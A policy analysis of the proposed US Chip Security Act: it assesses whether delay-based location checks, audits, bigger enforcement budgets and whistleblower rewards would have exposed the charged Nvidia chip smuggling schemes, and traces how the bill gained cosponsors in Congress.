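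Fleet Intelligence makes it hard to call tracking chips "infeasible" when their owners cooperate, but it does not show that the method works against an owner who wants to deceive it. It also means that Nvidia might satisfy much of the Act with measures it has already announced, especially as the company promises physical checks after delivery. A law would still bind other chipmakers, such as AMD, and prevent Nvidia from dropping the programme when political pressure eased.

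### Backdoors, kill switches and foreign customers

Nvidia has said that its chips should have "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A backdoor is a hidden way into a system, which hackers or a hostile government could use if they found it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that pings need no such access. The owner would install the software openly, and the check would locate a chip to within about 50 miles without revealing anything about its computations. The group contrasts this with the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device that gave the American government a way to read private messages. It also quotes Nvidia's view that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors".

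That is a strong reply to concerns about secret access, but it makes enforcement harder because an owner who controls the software can switch it off. The June amendment partly addresses this by allowing Commerce to require a report when a chip fails its check. The company would only need to notice that the chip had stopped responding, not control it remotely.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund overstates two of the bill's protections. It claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the relevant clause only bars reading the Act as directing Commerce to require one. The June text also preserves Commerce's other enforcement powers, so the clause would not stop Commerce from requiring a kill switch if one of those powers allowed it. The group argues that location data would stay with companies unless they found evidence of diversion, but the bill would let Commerce keep a record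 of every covered chip's location and user, and demand the information needed to maintain it.

Foreign customers might therefore have reason to worry even if the technology is secure. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman compares the chip bills to a 1998 law he voted for, which put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. He fears that AI customers will likewise turn to China. He notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips there in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

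The comparison fits tighter licensing better than location checks, which do not stop an approved customer from buying or using a chip. Huawei's sales inside China are also weak evidence of whether a company in Malaysia or Brazil would reject an Nvidia chip because of a location check. Supporters instead expect the government to allow more exports once it can verify where chips go. Under the June text, Commerce would recommend such changes but would not have to make them.

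Foster's plans strengthen Nvidia's warning about kill switches. He told MIT Technology Review that in 2027 he would introduce a stricter bill requiring a licence to operate an advanced GPU, with a check before the chip could connect. Whoever controlled those licences could keep a chip offline, a power that the current bill does not require anyone to have.

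## Whether location verification would have exposed the charged schemes

Supporters of the Chip Security Act put most of their hopes in the delay-based check, or timing check, one of the methods the Act would accept. This check can show that a chip is near a trusted server but not that it is in China, which limits what it could have revealed about the charged schemes.

### How a timing check works

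The check has four steps:

1. A trusted server at a known location, or "landmark", sends the chip a new random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key built into its hardware and returns the result.
3. The server checks the signature, which shows which chip answered.
4. The server measures how long the reply took and works out the farthest away the chip could be.

The number has to be new and unpredictable so that a valid reply proves the chip answered just then. The chip has to sign its reply because an ordinary ping shows only that some machine replied. Semiconductor Engineering quotes Scott Best of Rambus, which designs chip security, as calling this problem "solvable with authenticated network connectivity".

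Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond (ms). The message has to travel out and back, so:

maximum distance in km = 200 × round-trip time in ms ÷ 2

A 10 ms round trip puts the chip within 1,000 km of the server. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 ms. A chip that answers a Singapore server in 10 ms therefore cannot be in Shenzhen, though it could be in Kuala Lumpur or Jakarta. The measured time also includes the time the chip takes to sign its reply, so the calculated limit can overstate the chip's distance but not understate it.

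Thailand is harder to cover than Malaysia because the nearest part of China is only about 800 km from Bangkok. A server in Bangkok would need to receive a chip's reply within about 8 ms to rule out China. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also notes that location estimates need to be unusually accurate for chips near a restricted country's border.

A slow answer proves much less about a chip's location than a fast one, because cables rarely run straight and busy networks delay messages. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), reports that an average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 ms. That is roughly as long as one between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away.

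IAPS also gave the example of a Japanese company that buys a chip for a data centre in Tokyo. Using real ping times between cities, it found that a message from a server in Osaka took 4.665 ms each way to Tokyo, which puts the chip within 933 km of the server and rules out China. If the company had instead resold the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the message would have taken 24.24 ms each way. That gives a limit of 4,848 km, which includes both Shanghai and Tokyo, so the measurement would not show whether the chip had moved or the network was slow.

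A timing check can therefore confirm that a chip is somewhere it is allowed to be, but cannot prove that it is somewhere it is not. In practice, the warning sign is a reply that comes late or never comes. AI Frontiers suggests that regulators could treat an unusually wide range of possible locations as a red flag in itself.

### What the demonstrations measured

Engineers have demonstrated the method on H100s. According to Transformer, they used Google Cloud servers, which suggests a network of landmarks would not need purpose-built machines. Avellar and Grunewald call the prototype "rudimentary". Dorsey mentions the demonstration and writes that the method can provide country-level precision, while the Center for AI Safety Action Fund gives a figure of about 50 miles. None of these four accounts reports how many H100s the engineers tested or how far off the estimates were.

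The 50-mile figure is hard to achieve. By the formula above, a server can guarantee that a chip is within 50 miles (about 80 km) only if the reply arrives within 0.8 ms. The server would have to be in or near the same city as the chip and have a fast connection to it. Otherwise the estimate must rely on statistics about how the local network usually behaves.

The best published measurements concern other chips. In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) rented GPUs and timed the connection to them from a public network of measurement devices. Using 168 devices, they placed a machine with a B200 within 44 km of its claimed data centre and rejected all 11 false locations they tried. The round trip from the nearest device took 0.79 ms. They placed a machine with a V100, an older chip, only within 270 km, because the nearest reliable device was farther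 away.

In another test, Alpay and Alpay used a sparser set of landmarks and could say only that a machine supposedly in Sofia was within 3,168 km of one of them. They could not rule out Reykjavik. Accuracy therefore depended heavily on where the landmarks were. All these tests timed the host computer's ordinary network replies, not a signed reply from the GPU, so they show how well the timing works but not how well the complete check would work.

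*Location Verification for AI Chips*, an unsigned proposal with the same title as the IAPS paper, cites research with a typical error below 100 km. One study used 80 landmarks in Europe, and another reached similar precision with 450 in the United States. Neither covered Southeast Asia, where most of the charged shipments changed hands.

Part of that precision comes from calibration, in which the landmarks time messages sent between them and fit a curve that about 95% of the measurements fall below. This gives a tighter estimate than the speed of light does, but it will sometimes be wrong. The unsigned *Location Verification for AI Chips* therefore recommends taking the fastest of about 20 pings and flagging a chip only if suspicious readings persist over hours or days.

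Nvidia has privately demonstrated its own timing software to customers, according to TechInformed. The Decoder describes the software's accuracy as comparable to that of other internet-based location services, but Nvidia has not given a margin of error in kilometres.

In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) tested another way to identify the chip that answers. They used tiny manufacturing differences between chips as fingerprints because they were concerned that someone with physical access to a chip might learn its secret key. Among 24 H200s, they identified the correct chip in 98.8% of single tests, and every time when they ran the test twice. But they did not test location, and each run took about 2.9 seconds. If the running time varied by 10 ms, or a third of one percent, the distance estimate would shift by 1,000 km.

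### Audits, attestations, software and timing

Avellar and Grunewald rate timing checks as highly effective, like on-site inspections, but the two methods miss different things.

| Method | Cost | Speed | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site audit | High; trained staff must travel to each site | Slow to arrange; covers one day | Later moves; undeclared sites; replicas, unless the auditor tests them |
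| Live video inspection | Lower than a visit | Quick to repeat; fixed cameras can run continuously | Staged or faked scenes; anything off camera |
| Company attestation | Low | As often as the rules require | False or mistaken statements; moves between reports |
| Inventory software | Low once installed | Continuous while it runs | Chips without the software; chips in boxes or offline |
| Timing check | Under $1 million for firmware; $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for servers | Near real time | Chips in transit, in storage, switched off or offline |

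Avellar and Grunewald do not rate attestations and inventory software separately, so those rows are inferences from what they write about company records and networked chips. An attestation rule could be modelled on an existing BIS requirement that one group of approved data-centre operators keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

The cost of timing checks is uncertain. IAPS estimated in 2024 that a few dozen landmark servers would be enough to combat smuggling, and that the system would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. The table's larger figure assumes $25,000 a year per server, so even 40 servers would cost $1 million a year. Neither estimate includes the cost of investigating alarms.

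Some chips would stop responding to location checks simply because they had failed. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing centre, where technicians replaced about 0.45% of the chips each year. At that rate, about 4,500 chips in a fleet of a million would fail each year, roughly ten times the number that allegedly reached China in the Florida case. Investigators would therefore have to look for patterns, such as a customer that bought 400 chips, none of which ever responded, because 400 unresponsive chips scattered across the fleet would go unnoticed.

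Inspections could also miss smuggled chips if inspectors visit only approved data centres. Avellar and Grunewald note that international nuclear inspectors failed to find Iraq's secret weapons programme before 1991 partly because they concentrated on declared facilities. The two researchers recommend using timing checks as a continuous first screen, followed by video or a visit when something looks wrong. BIS could do some of this work itself, but the system of accredited private auditors they propose does not exist yet.

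### Testing the method on the Florida case

Most of the charged shipments took place before Congress received the bill. To test it fairly against them, we have to assume that the June 2026 version had become law earlier, with rules in force by the start of 2024. We also have to assume that Commerce required timing checks and gave buyers, say, 60 days after delivery to install a chip and have it respond to a check.

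Timing checks are a poor fit for the Florida case because the 400 chips that allegedly reached China were A100s, which probably could not have signed a suitable reply without extra hardware. The newer H100 can produce a signed report from a "root of trust", a secure component on the chip, according to an article in ACM Queue. Intel runs a service that checks such reports, and its list of supported Nvidia chips includes the H100 and B200 but not the A100 (Intel, 2026).

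Engineers could put a separate secure processor beside an older chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that the processor would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and fit to existing chips.

The bill would have covered the A100, but not the first sale, because it was domestic. The duty to secure the chips would have begun when the defendants exported them. By the government's account, the defendants were hiding the exports, so they were unlikely to have registered the chips for location checks. If the chips were unregistered, nobody would have expected a response from them, and a missing response would not have triggered an alert.

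If Nvidia had registered every capable chip at its first sale, including domestic sales, the result could have been different. The first A100s left in October 2024, so an alert 60 days later would have come in December, before the last chips had gone. BIS agents could then have visited the buyer in Tampa without a foreign government's help, and might have stopped some of the 400 chips from leaving.

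Location data would have helped little with the two later shipments, of H100s and H200s, because agents stopped those anyway. A simpler check, comparing a customer's order with its line of business, might also have worked earlier. Avellar and Grunewald describe this method but rate it "low" because a careful smuggler can set up a plausible front. In this case, a company called Janford Realtor was not a plausible buyer of AI chips. But the check depends on an honest seller, and prosecutors accuse the seller of knowing about the scheme.

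### Testing the method on the Texas case

Hsu bought H100s and H200s, which have the hardware to sign replies. Nvidia's current monitoring software offers attestation only for newer chips, so these models might have needed additional software.

Whether the bill would have covered Hsu's purchases depends on what he told his sellers. He claimed to be buying for customers in the United States, Malaysia and Thailand. A chip supposedly staying in the United States would have raised the same problem as in the Florida case. If Hsu had said a chip was going to Malaysia, the seller would have known that the bill applied, and Commerce could have demanded to know which data centre would receive it. Hsu would then have needed the chip to respond to a location check from that data centre.

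Hsu's exports began in October 2024, so chips would have first missed the assumed deadline for answering a location check in December. The earliest known seizure in the wider Texas investigation came in February 2025, and Hsu's exports continued until May, so an alert in December could have cut the scheme short. The alert would have gone first to the company running the check and then, if Commerce had made reporting compulsory, to BIS. Agents would have had good reason to visit a buyer that the US attorney later described as having almost no assets.

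The charges against Gong and Yuan concern GPUs that were boxed up in American warehouses and so could not have responded to a timing check. Agents uncovered that part of the scheme through ordinary investigation, which such a check could not have replaced.

### Testing the method on the Supermicro case

Location verification would have had its best chance against the alleged Supermicro scheme. The servers contained H100s, H200s and B200s, all of which have the hardware to sign a reply. They also went openly from a large manufacturer to a named foreign company, so the manufacturer would have known that the Act applied and where the chips were supposed to be.

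The outcome would have depended heavily on the method it chose. If it had chosen audits, its August 2025 count of alleged replicas might have passed as compliance.

With timing checks, the manufacturer would have expected thousands of chips to start responding from Southeast Asia. For the $510 million in servers allegedly diverted in spring 2025, the 60-day deadline would have triggered an alert in late June or July. That would have been too late to stop those servers, but a month or two before the audit and about eight months before the arrests.

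Location checks on earlier purchases offered a better chance to expose the smuggling. Company-1 had been buying since 2024, and the Justice Department alleges that the scheme "became more brazen over time". If many of the 2024 servers had also gone to China, their failure to respond to the checks could have warned the manufacturer before April 2025. It could then have refused to ship more until the earlier servers responded. The department has not said how many servers moved in 2024, so it is unclear how much hardware this would have kept out of China.

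Company-1 also claimed to be keeping servers in warehouses, which would have explained any failure to respond to timing checks. A genuine server in a box would not have responded, and neither would one that had gone to China. Timing checks alone could not have distinguished the two, so someone would have had to visit the warehouses.

Inspectors could have quickly found out during a visit whether the servers were genuine by asking them for signed replies, as Avellar and Grunewald recommend, since a replica cannot produce one. They would not have had to test every server. If all of them were replicas, a single test would have exposed the scheme. Even if only half were replicas, the chance that ten servers picked at random were all genuine would have been about one in a thousand. The test requires the chip to be able to prove its identity, but it does not require landmarks or timing.

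The alert would also have had to reach someone who would act on it. If it had gone only to the manufacturer, managers might have tried to override it, as two of them allegedly did with the compliance team's holds on shipments. An alert sent directly to BIS would have been harder to suppress, but the June text lets Commerce decide whether to require reports of failed checks. BIS would then have needed staff to follow up on those reports, which AI Frontiers warns regulators may struggle to do without more people and money.

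### Prevention, detection and proof

| Case | Preventing shipments | Detecting diversion | Proving it in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | Unlikely under the June text; possible for some A100s if Nvidia had registered capable chips at the first sale | Unlikely, because of the older chips and the domestic sale | Little to add to the alleged messages, contracts and payments |
| Texas | Possible for exports after December 2024 | Possible for chips with a declared foreign destination | Could have contradicted Hsu's claims about his customers |
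| Supermicro | Possible for later orders, if earlier servers had stayed silent | Likely, if someone outside the scheme had followed up | Could have contradicted Company-1's claim to be the end user |

At best, a timing check would have prevented shipments indirectly, by giving a seller or an official a reason to stop the next order.

Detection is easier when smugglers install the chips before moving them. The American Security Fund and GeoComply (2026), an advocacy group and a company that sells location technology, cite a report in The Information that the Chinese company DeepSeek obtained chips this way. Its suppliers reportedly installed servers containing the chips in data centres outside China, let inspectors see them, then dismantled the servers and shipped them. A timing check would have recorded a whole group of chips responding normally and then suddenly stopping. In the Supermicro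 case, by contrast, Company-1 may never have installed the servers, so a timing check might never have received a response from their chips.

No method in the bill would detect every diverted chip. Chips that are switched off or offline do not respond to location checks, and chips sold before the rules took effect might never be registered. An owner who controls the hardware may also tamper with the check. IAPS compares an imperfect system to a spam filter, which is useful even though some spam gets through. That comparison applies better to ordinary smugglers than to a government with the time and money to evade the system.

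In court, a fast answer is better evidence than a slow one because it could show that a particular chip was still in the region at a particular time, which could help clear a buyer. A slow or missing answer could have an innocent cause, and it would not show who moved the chip or whether that person knew a licence was required.

A location rule could still help prosecutors by making buyers state in writing where their servers are. If Company-1 had certified that its servers were running in its own data centre, but the landmarks had never received a response from any of them, prosecutors could have compared the signed statement with the server logs and asked the person who signed it to explain the difference.

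## The argument that existing law is enough

Nvidia has cited three of the prosecutions as evidence that existing controls work. After the first arrests, in August 2025, a spokesperson said the case against Geng and Yang "demonstrates that smuggling is a nonstarter" (iTiger's *Two Chinese nationals in California accused of illegally shipping Nvidia AI chips to China*). When prosecutors charged the Supermicro defendants in March 2026, Nvidia called the enforcement mechanisms "rigorous and effective" (CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation*). A week later, it said the case against Zheng, Kelly and English showed that "our due diligence process works well" (CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*).

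Nvidia did not develop these remarks into a full argument, but they can support a strong one. Sending controlled chips to China without a licence was already a felony. Investigators uncovered several schemes without any signal from the chips and charged people at every stage, from front-company owners to a server maker's co-founder. Agents and cautious sellers stopped some of the hardware. Anyone planning a similar scheme now knows it could mean up to 20 years in prison. Enforcement became much tougher only in 2025, so the smuggling of 2023 and 2024 may be a poor guide to how well the law deters people today.

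### Critics who do not claim that the law works

Most opponents of a mandate do not argue that existing law is enough. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) condemned diversion but objected that the technology was unproven and could undermine trust in American chips. It did not claim that prosecutions had solved the problem. Shao (2026), in a New York University law journal, criticises the bill for ambiguous language and a lack of enforcement mechanisms, which would be faults even if existing law were failing.

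Other critics agree with the bill's sponsors that enforcement is too weak. CSIS rejects a hardware mandate but wants a stronger BIS. In Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council, another trade group, also asks for more BIS funding and staff. He accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify where chips are, but he objects to a government requirement, which he thinks would let Chinese rivals advertise their products as "tracking-free".

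The officials who enforce the law do not say it works well enough either. David Peters, who runs export enforcement at BIS, told a House subcommittee in February 2026 that the Texas and Florida cases showed his office "punches well above its weight". But Peters (2026) also said that the growing volume and complexity of violations "plainly outpace our current resources".

### What the known cases can prove

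Nobody in this debate disputes that the conduct was already criminal. The disagreement is about how often the government finds out.

Ordinary methods exposed some schemes. In the first California case, an American export control officer in Singapore could not verify that the chips had arrived, and the supposed buyer did not exist at its listed address, according to iTiger. The Zheng case began in early 2024 with an anonymous email to BIS. CRN reports that the sender attached screenshots of the defendants' messages about the deal. A location check could not have produced that evidence, and the chips never left the seller.

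These successes don't show how many schemes BIS missed. Investigators had a false address in one case, an informant in another, and incorrect shipping information in Texas. A smuggler with a real company, loyal staff and consistent paperwork would leave none of those clues. The charged schemes may account for 2% to 40% of the chips smuggled through 2025, depending on the assumptions.

The claim that enforcement stopped shipments has similar limits. Agents in the Florida case stopped two exports, including 50 H200s that the government wants forfeited, according to Fortune (2026), but 400 A100s had allegedly already gone to China. In the Supermicro case, the servers had allegedly left before the manufacturer's audit. By then, the manufacturer had a commercial reason to keep shipping to Company-1. In one quarter of the manufacturer's 2024 financial year, Company-1 brought in about $99.7 million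 in revenue and ranked eleventh among customers by profit, according to CRN's report on the indictment.

Nvidia's best example is the Zheng case, because the sale failed. But the server maker refunded the money already paid, so the failed attempt cost little. In April 2024, English allegedly tried again, requesting 500 H100s for a different Thai company. The arrests came almost two years later, after border officers at Newark airport detained Kelly's phone in February 2026 and found a group chat called "GPU Partnership".

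Nvidia was slower to act on Megaspeed. Huang testified that he learned of a federal investigation into the company "sometime in 2024", but Nvidia did not put it on its no-sale list until the summer of 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘I need to be more careful’* (2026). Whether or not Megaspeed smuggled chips, Nvidia kept it as a customer for at least five months after learning of the investigation, which is evidence against the claim that Nvidia's checks work well.

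### When smuggling stops paying

Whether penalties deter smugglers depends on how likely they are to be caught. A simple calculation illustrates this, though it does not estimate any real smuggler's profits.

Suppose a smuggler buys a cargo and sells it in China for a profit equal to a share *m* of its value. A smuggler who is caught loses the cargo and pays a penalty of *f* times its value. If *p* is the chance of getting caught, the expected profit, as a share of the cargo's value, is:

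(1 − *p*) × *m* − *p* × (1 + *f*)

Smuggling stops paying when this reaches zero, which happens at:

*p* = *m* ÷ (1 + *m* + *f*)

If *m* is 0.5 and *f* is 2, a 0.5 ÷ 3.5, or about 14%, chance of capture would cancel out the smuggler's expected profit. On a $10 million cargo, the smuggler would gain $5 million by getting away with it and lose $30 million by getting caught.

These numbers are plausible for AI chips. Epoch AI's resale prices of 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price imply a profit of 0.5 to 1 times the cargo's value, before expenses. A penalty of twice the value is the current civil maximum for large orders. The result changes a great deal with the assumptions:

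| Situation | *m* | *f* | Chance of capture at which smuggling stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggler loses the cargo and pays the current maximum | 0.5 | 2 | 14% |
| Chips sell for twice their original price | 1 | 2 | 25% |
| Congress doubles the maximum fine | 0.5 | 4 | 9% |
| Smuggler loses the cargo but cannot pay a fine | 0.5 | 0 | 33% |
| Smuggler pays the fine but has already sold the chips and keeps the proceeds | 0.5 | 2 | 25% |

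The last row uses a different formula, *m* ÷ *f*, because the smuggler keeps the profit and loses only the fine. That row is relevant because many of the arrests came months after the chips had allegedly reached China. If prosecutors also recover the proceeds through forfeiture, the figure falls back to 14%.

In every row, smuggling makes money if the true chance of capture is near 2% and loses money if it is near 40%, so the available estimates cannot show whether existing penalties are enough. They also measure the share of smuggled chips that prosecutors have tied to a charged scheme, which is only a rough guide to the risk on one shipment.

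Malaysian customs officers were still seizing servers in June and October 2026, ten and 14 months after the first American arrests, so the arrests had evidently not deterred every smuggler. The arrests were well publicised and could have deterred others by making smuggling seem riskier, but the seizures cannot show how many.

Nvidia's refusal to service or update diverted products should reduce what buyers will pay and therefore lower *m*. But the resale prices suggest that many Chinese buyers have been willing to pay well above the normal price.

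### What prison terms and hired intermediaries change

The calculation so far includes only money. Prison also punishes smugglers who have no assets to lose, but the punishment does not grow in proportion to the cargo's value. Suppose a smuggler considers the likely sentence as bad as losing $5 million. That lowers the break-even chance of capture from 14% to about 6% on a $1 million cargo, but makes almost no difference on a $100 million cargo. Prison should therefore discourage small dealers more than the organisers of very large schemes, unless judges give much longer sentences for larger cargoes.

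Smugglers are more likely to be caught the more shipments they make. If each shipment carries an independent 5% chance of being caught, someone who makes 20 has a 64% chance of being caught at least once. ALX Solutions allegedly made more than 20. A seized phone can also expose earlier shipments and lead to charges for years of sales.

Organisers can pass much of this risk to other people. In the Florida case, two Chinese companies allegedly sent the money, while the four people charged all lived in the United States. The defendants paid one another commissions, which the indictment calls "kickbacks", according to *Tech company CTO and others indicted for exporting Nvidia chips to China* (Brodkin, 2025).

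Splitting the roles between an organiser and an intermediary can make a shipment profitable when one smuggler acting alone would expect to lose money. Suppose an organiser in China hires an American intermediary to export a $10 million cargo, and the chance of capture is 20%. One smuggler who did everything and could pay the maximum fine would expect to lose $2 million. Now suppose that the organiser is beyond the reach of US prosecutors, and the intermediary has no money for a fine but considers prison as bad as losing $5 million. The intermediary would want a fee of at least $1.25 million, payable on success. At that fee, the organiser would make $3.75 million four times out of five and lose the $10 million cargo otherwise, for an expected profit of $1 million.

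Longer sentences would still help, because intermediaries would demand higher fees. But longer sentences would do little to deter an intermediary who avoids asking questions. English allegedly wrote to his partners, "Only thing I ask is nothing illegally is going on", and said he could not risk his relationship with the server maker. Losing access to scarce chips may be a more immediate threat to a legitimate distributor than prison.

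### More money and staff for BIS

A middle position is to strengthen enforcement without adding requirements for the chips themselves. The Trump administration has twice asked Congress to fund this. For the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025, it requested $303 million for BIS, according to Axios (2025). The Senate Appropriations Committee proposed $211 million, an increase of $20 million, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version* (2025). BIS received $235 million, according to Mondaq, which was about two-fifths of the increase the administration had sought.

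The administration requested $450 million and a total of 1,077 positions for 2027, including 290 more enforcement agents, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Kessler (2026) told Congress in *FY27 BIS Budget* that the enforcement unit had "more cases and leads than they can handle".

| Fiscal year | All of BIS | Enforcement unit |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, enacted | $191 million | $87 million |
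| 2026, requested | $303 million | About $194 million |
| 2026, enacted | $235 million | $122 million |
| 2027, requested | $450 million | $301 million |

Kessler's request would expand the enforcement unit from 299 positions to 669. The unit polices exports of every kind, including machine tools and software, so only some of its staff would work on AI chips. Kessler also said the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger", which literally means at least a hundredfold, while his request would slightly more than double its staff. GAO, the audit agency of Congress, found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan and had last attempted bureau-wide planning in 2016, so it is hard to say how many agents would be enough.

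Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, urged Congress to approve the whole $215 million increase. The House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill* would cut total spending in that part of the budget by $670 million, so a large increase for BIS would mean deeper cuts to other agencies.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said new agents would pay for themselves through fines (Roll Call (2026)). Recent figures support him: Peters reported that his unit cost $87 million in fiscal 2025 and generated $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution. But a few corporate settlements can make up most of such a total. In February 2026 BIS announced a $252 million settlement with Applied Materials, a maker of chipmaking equipment, more than all the penalties in the previous fiscal year. A shell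 company like Hao Global has far less money to collect. If enforcement deterred more violations, it would bring in fewer fines.

Hiring more agents would cost much more than location checks. The requested increase for the enforcement unit is $179 million a year, at least 14 times the $2.5 million to $12.5 million estimated for a network of timing servers. This comparison overstates the servers' advantage, since agents also make arrests and would have to investigate any alerts. If location data helped BIS direct its staff, as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues, each new agent would be more useful, so a larger budget would strengthen the case for location verification.

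Location verification and hiring agents also both depend on an administration that wants to restrict China's supply of chips. Senator Warren, who supports the mandate, said at the December hearing that the administration "had the tools to stop these chips" and asked why it had not, according to Hendrix. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Transformer that location verification only makes sense if the government cares about limiting China's access to chips.

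### More inspections and heavier penalties for sellers

BIS has few people abroad to inspect foreign buyers. It had 11 export control officers overseas in July 2025, when a House bill proposed a minimum of 20, according to Export Compliance Daily's *House Bill Would Add Export Control Officers at BIS* (2025). A year later, Kessler counted 25 enforcement officials overseas, apparently using a broader category, and asked for 65.

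How much that would deter smugglers depends on how many buyers officials visit and how often they detect fraud. If inspectors detected half of the fraudulent buyers they visited, they would have to visit about 29% of all buyers to give smugglers a 14% chance of being caught. The better they are at choosing suspicious buyers, the fewer visits they need. The Singapore check shows that a single visit can expose a fictitious buyer. Fraud by a real company is much harder to catch, as the Supermicro case shows.

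Congress could also put more pressure on sellers. A bill that FDD Action endorsed in April 2026 would raise the maximum civil penalty from twice the value of a transaction to four times. Another bill would extend the time limit for bringing a case from five years to ten. Under the current limit, the government has until October 2027 to bring charges over a shipment made in October 2022, the month the chip controls began.

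Peters argued that current fines are too low to deter violations. He compared them with a maximum of about $1.2 million for illegal arms exports, but the maximum for AI chips is often already higher. It can be twice the value of the order, which exceeds $1.2 million for any order over $600,000, and the orders in the chip cases were worth millions of dollars. The deterrence calculation suggests that a higher maximum would help if BIS could collect the larger fines.

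BIS can collect penalties from large companies. Total penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, according to Kessler, who said that businesses had previously treated violations as "a cost of doing business". But the corporate penalties he and Peters listed involved chipmaking equipment, design software and other products, not AI chips. BIS must show that a seller broke a rule even to impose a civil fine, and a server maker deceived by its customer may not have broken one.

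Sellers can reduce the risk by checking American buyers more carefully. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025), advised companies to identify the end user even when selling inside the United States, and to consider asking for a signed certificate. This advice would have applied to the domestic sales in Texas and Florida. But a certificate offers limited protection, since English allegedly supplied one for the 500 H100s.

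### Paying whistleblowers

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act is meant to help catch more smugglers by paying people who report them. The Senate passed it in May 2026 and sent it to the House. It would give whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines collected in cases that result from their information, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The House version applies to enforcement actions above $1 million, according to FDD Action. If BIS collected a $20 million fine over a $10 million order, the person who reported the order could receive $2 million to $6 million.

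BIS would have 120 days to set up a secure website for reports. It would have to start investigating credible reports within 60 days and update whistleblowers every 30 days during the investigation. The bill would also forbid employers from firing or harassing workers who lawfully report violations.

The scheme takes advantage of how many people smuggling requires. Brokers, warehouse workers, drivers and accountants may all see something suspicious. If ten people know about a shipment and each has an independent 1.5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one reports it is about 14%, the same as the break-even figure in the first example. Hiring more intermediaries protects the organiser from prison but also adds potential witnesses.

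Unlike a location check, a whistleblower can also help to show what defendants knew, and can do so before any chips leave. The informant in the Zheng case did this by sending messages. A reward might bring in more such reports, especially from employees who would otherwise fear losing their jobs.

The reward depends on the fines BIS collects, so it is worth more to someone who reports a large company than to someone who reports a shell company with no assets. American protection against being fired may also mean little to a warehouse worker in Malaysia or Hong Kong. BIS would also need staff to read the reports. The Zheng tip included screenshots and still took about two years to lead to an arrest, and Kessler says his agents already have more leads than they can follow.

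## Whether the prosecutions won support in Congress

At the end of July 2025, just before the first arrests, the Chip Security Act had 16 cosponsors in Congress. By late June 2026 it had 57, and in December congressional leaders agreed to attach it to the defence bill. Prosecutors brought their cases over the same months, but the dates only partly support the idea that the cases caused the bill's progress.

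### Support before the first arrests

Senator Cotton introduced the Senate bill alone on 8 May 2025 (U.S. Senate's *S. 1705* (2025)). A week later, four Republicans and four Democrats introduced the House version. They said it responded to "ongoing reports" of smuggling and cited a recent report on DeepSeek by the House China committee (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Krishnamoorthi, Foster, Huizenga, Moolenaar Introduce Bill to Stop Smuggling* (2025)). According to Asianet Newsable, that report concluded that DeepSeek used restricted Nvidia chips to develop its AI model.

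Journalists had supplied much of the other evidence. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) noted that Reuters and other news organisations had documented the flow of chips into China. Moolenaar was already blaming "shell companies and smuggling networks", and prosecutors later described the Florida and Texas schemes the same way.

The White House also took up the idea before anyone faced charges. President Trump's AI Action Plan, unveiled in July 2025 (CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*), recommended exploring location verification for advanced chips. That was weaker than a mandate, but it let Republicans present the Chip Security Act as the president's own policy. Huizenga and Moolenaar both did so when the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March 2026.

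### Who signed the bill, and when

A cosponsor is a member of Congress who formally adds their name to another member's bill. PolicyRisk, a website that tracks legislation, reproduces the dated cosponsor lists for the House bill and its Senate companion. The counts below exclude the lead sponsors, Huizenga and Cotton.

| Date | Event | House cosponsors | Senate cosponsors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 May 2025 | Introduction of the House bill | 7 | 0 |
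| 31 July 2025 | End of the last month without arrests | 13 | 3 |
| 19 November 2025 | Day before the Florida announcement | 30 | 7 |
| 7 December 2025 | Day before the Texas announcement | 30 | 7 |
| 18 March 2026 | Day before prosecutors unsealed the Supermicro indictment | 34 | 10 |
| 26 March 2026 | House committee vote | 35 | 10 |
| 23 June 2026 | Latest signature on either list | 36 | 21 |

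The House Select Committee on China also counted 30 House cosponsors on the day the Justice Department announced the Florida case.

Most of the House members who signed did so too early for the larger cases to have influenced them. Seventeen joined between 5 August and 7 November 2025, when the only publicly known American case was that of Geng and Yang. Only six joined after the Florida announcement, although the Texas and New York cases involved far more hardware. Randy Fine of Florida signed on 17 March 2026, the day of the Supermicro indictment, but prosecutors kept the indictment sealed for two more days.

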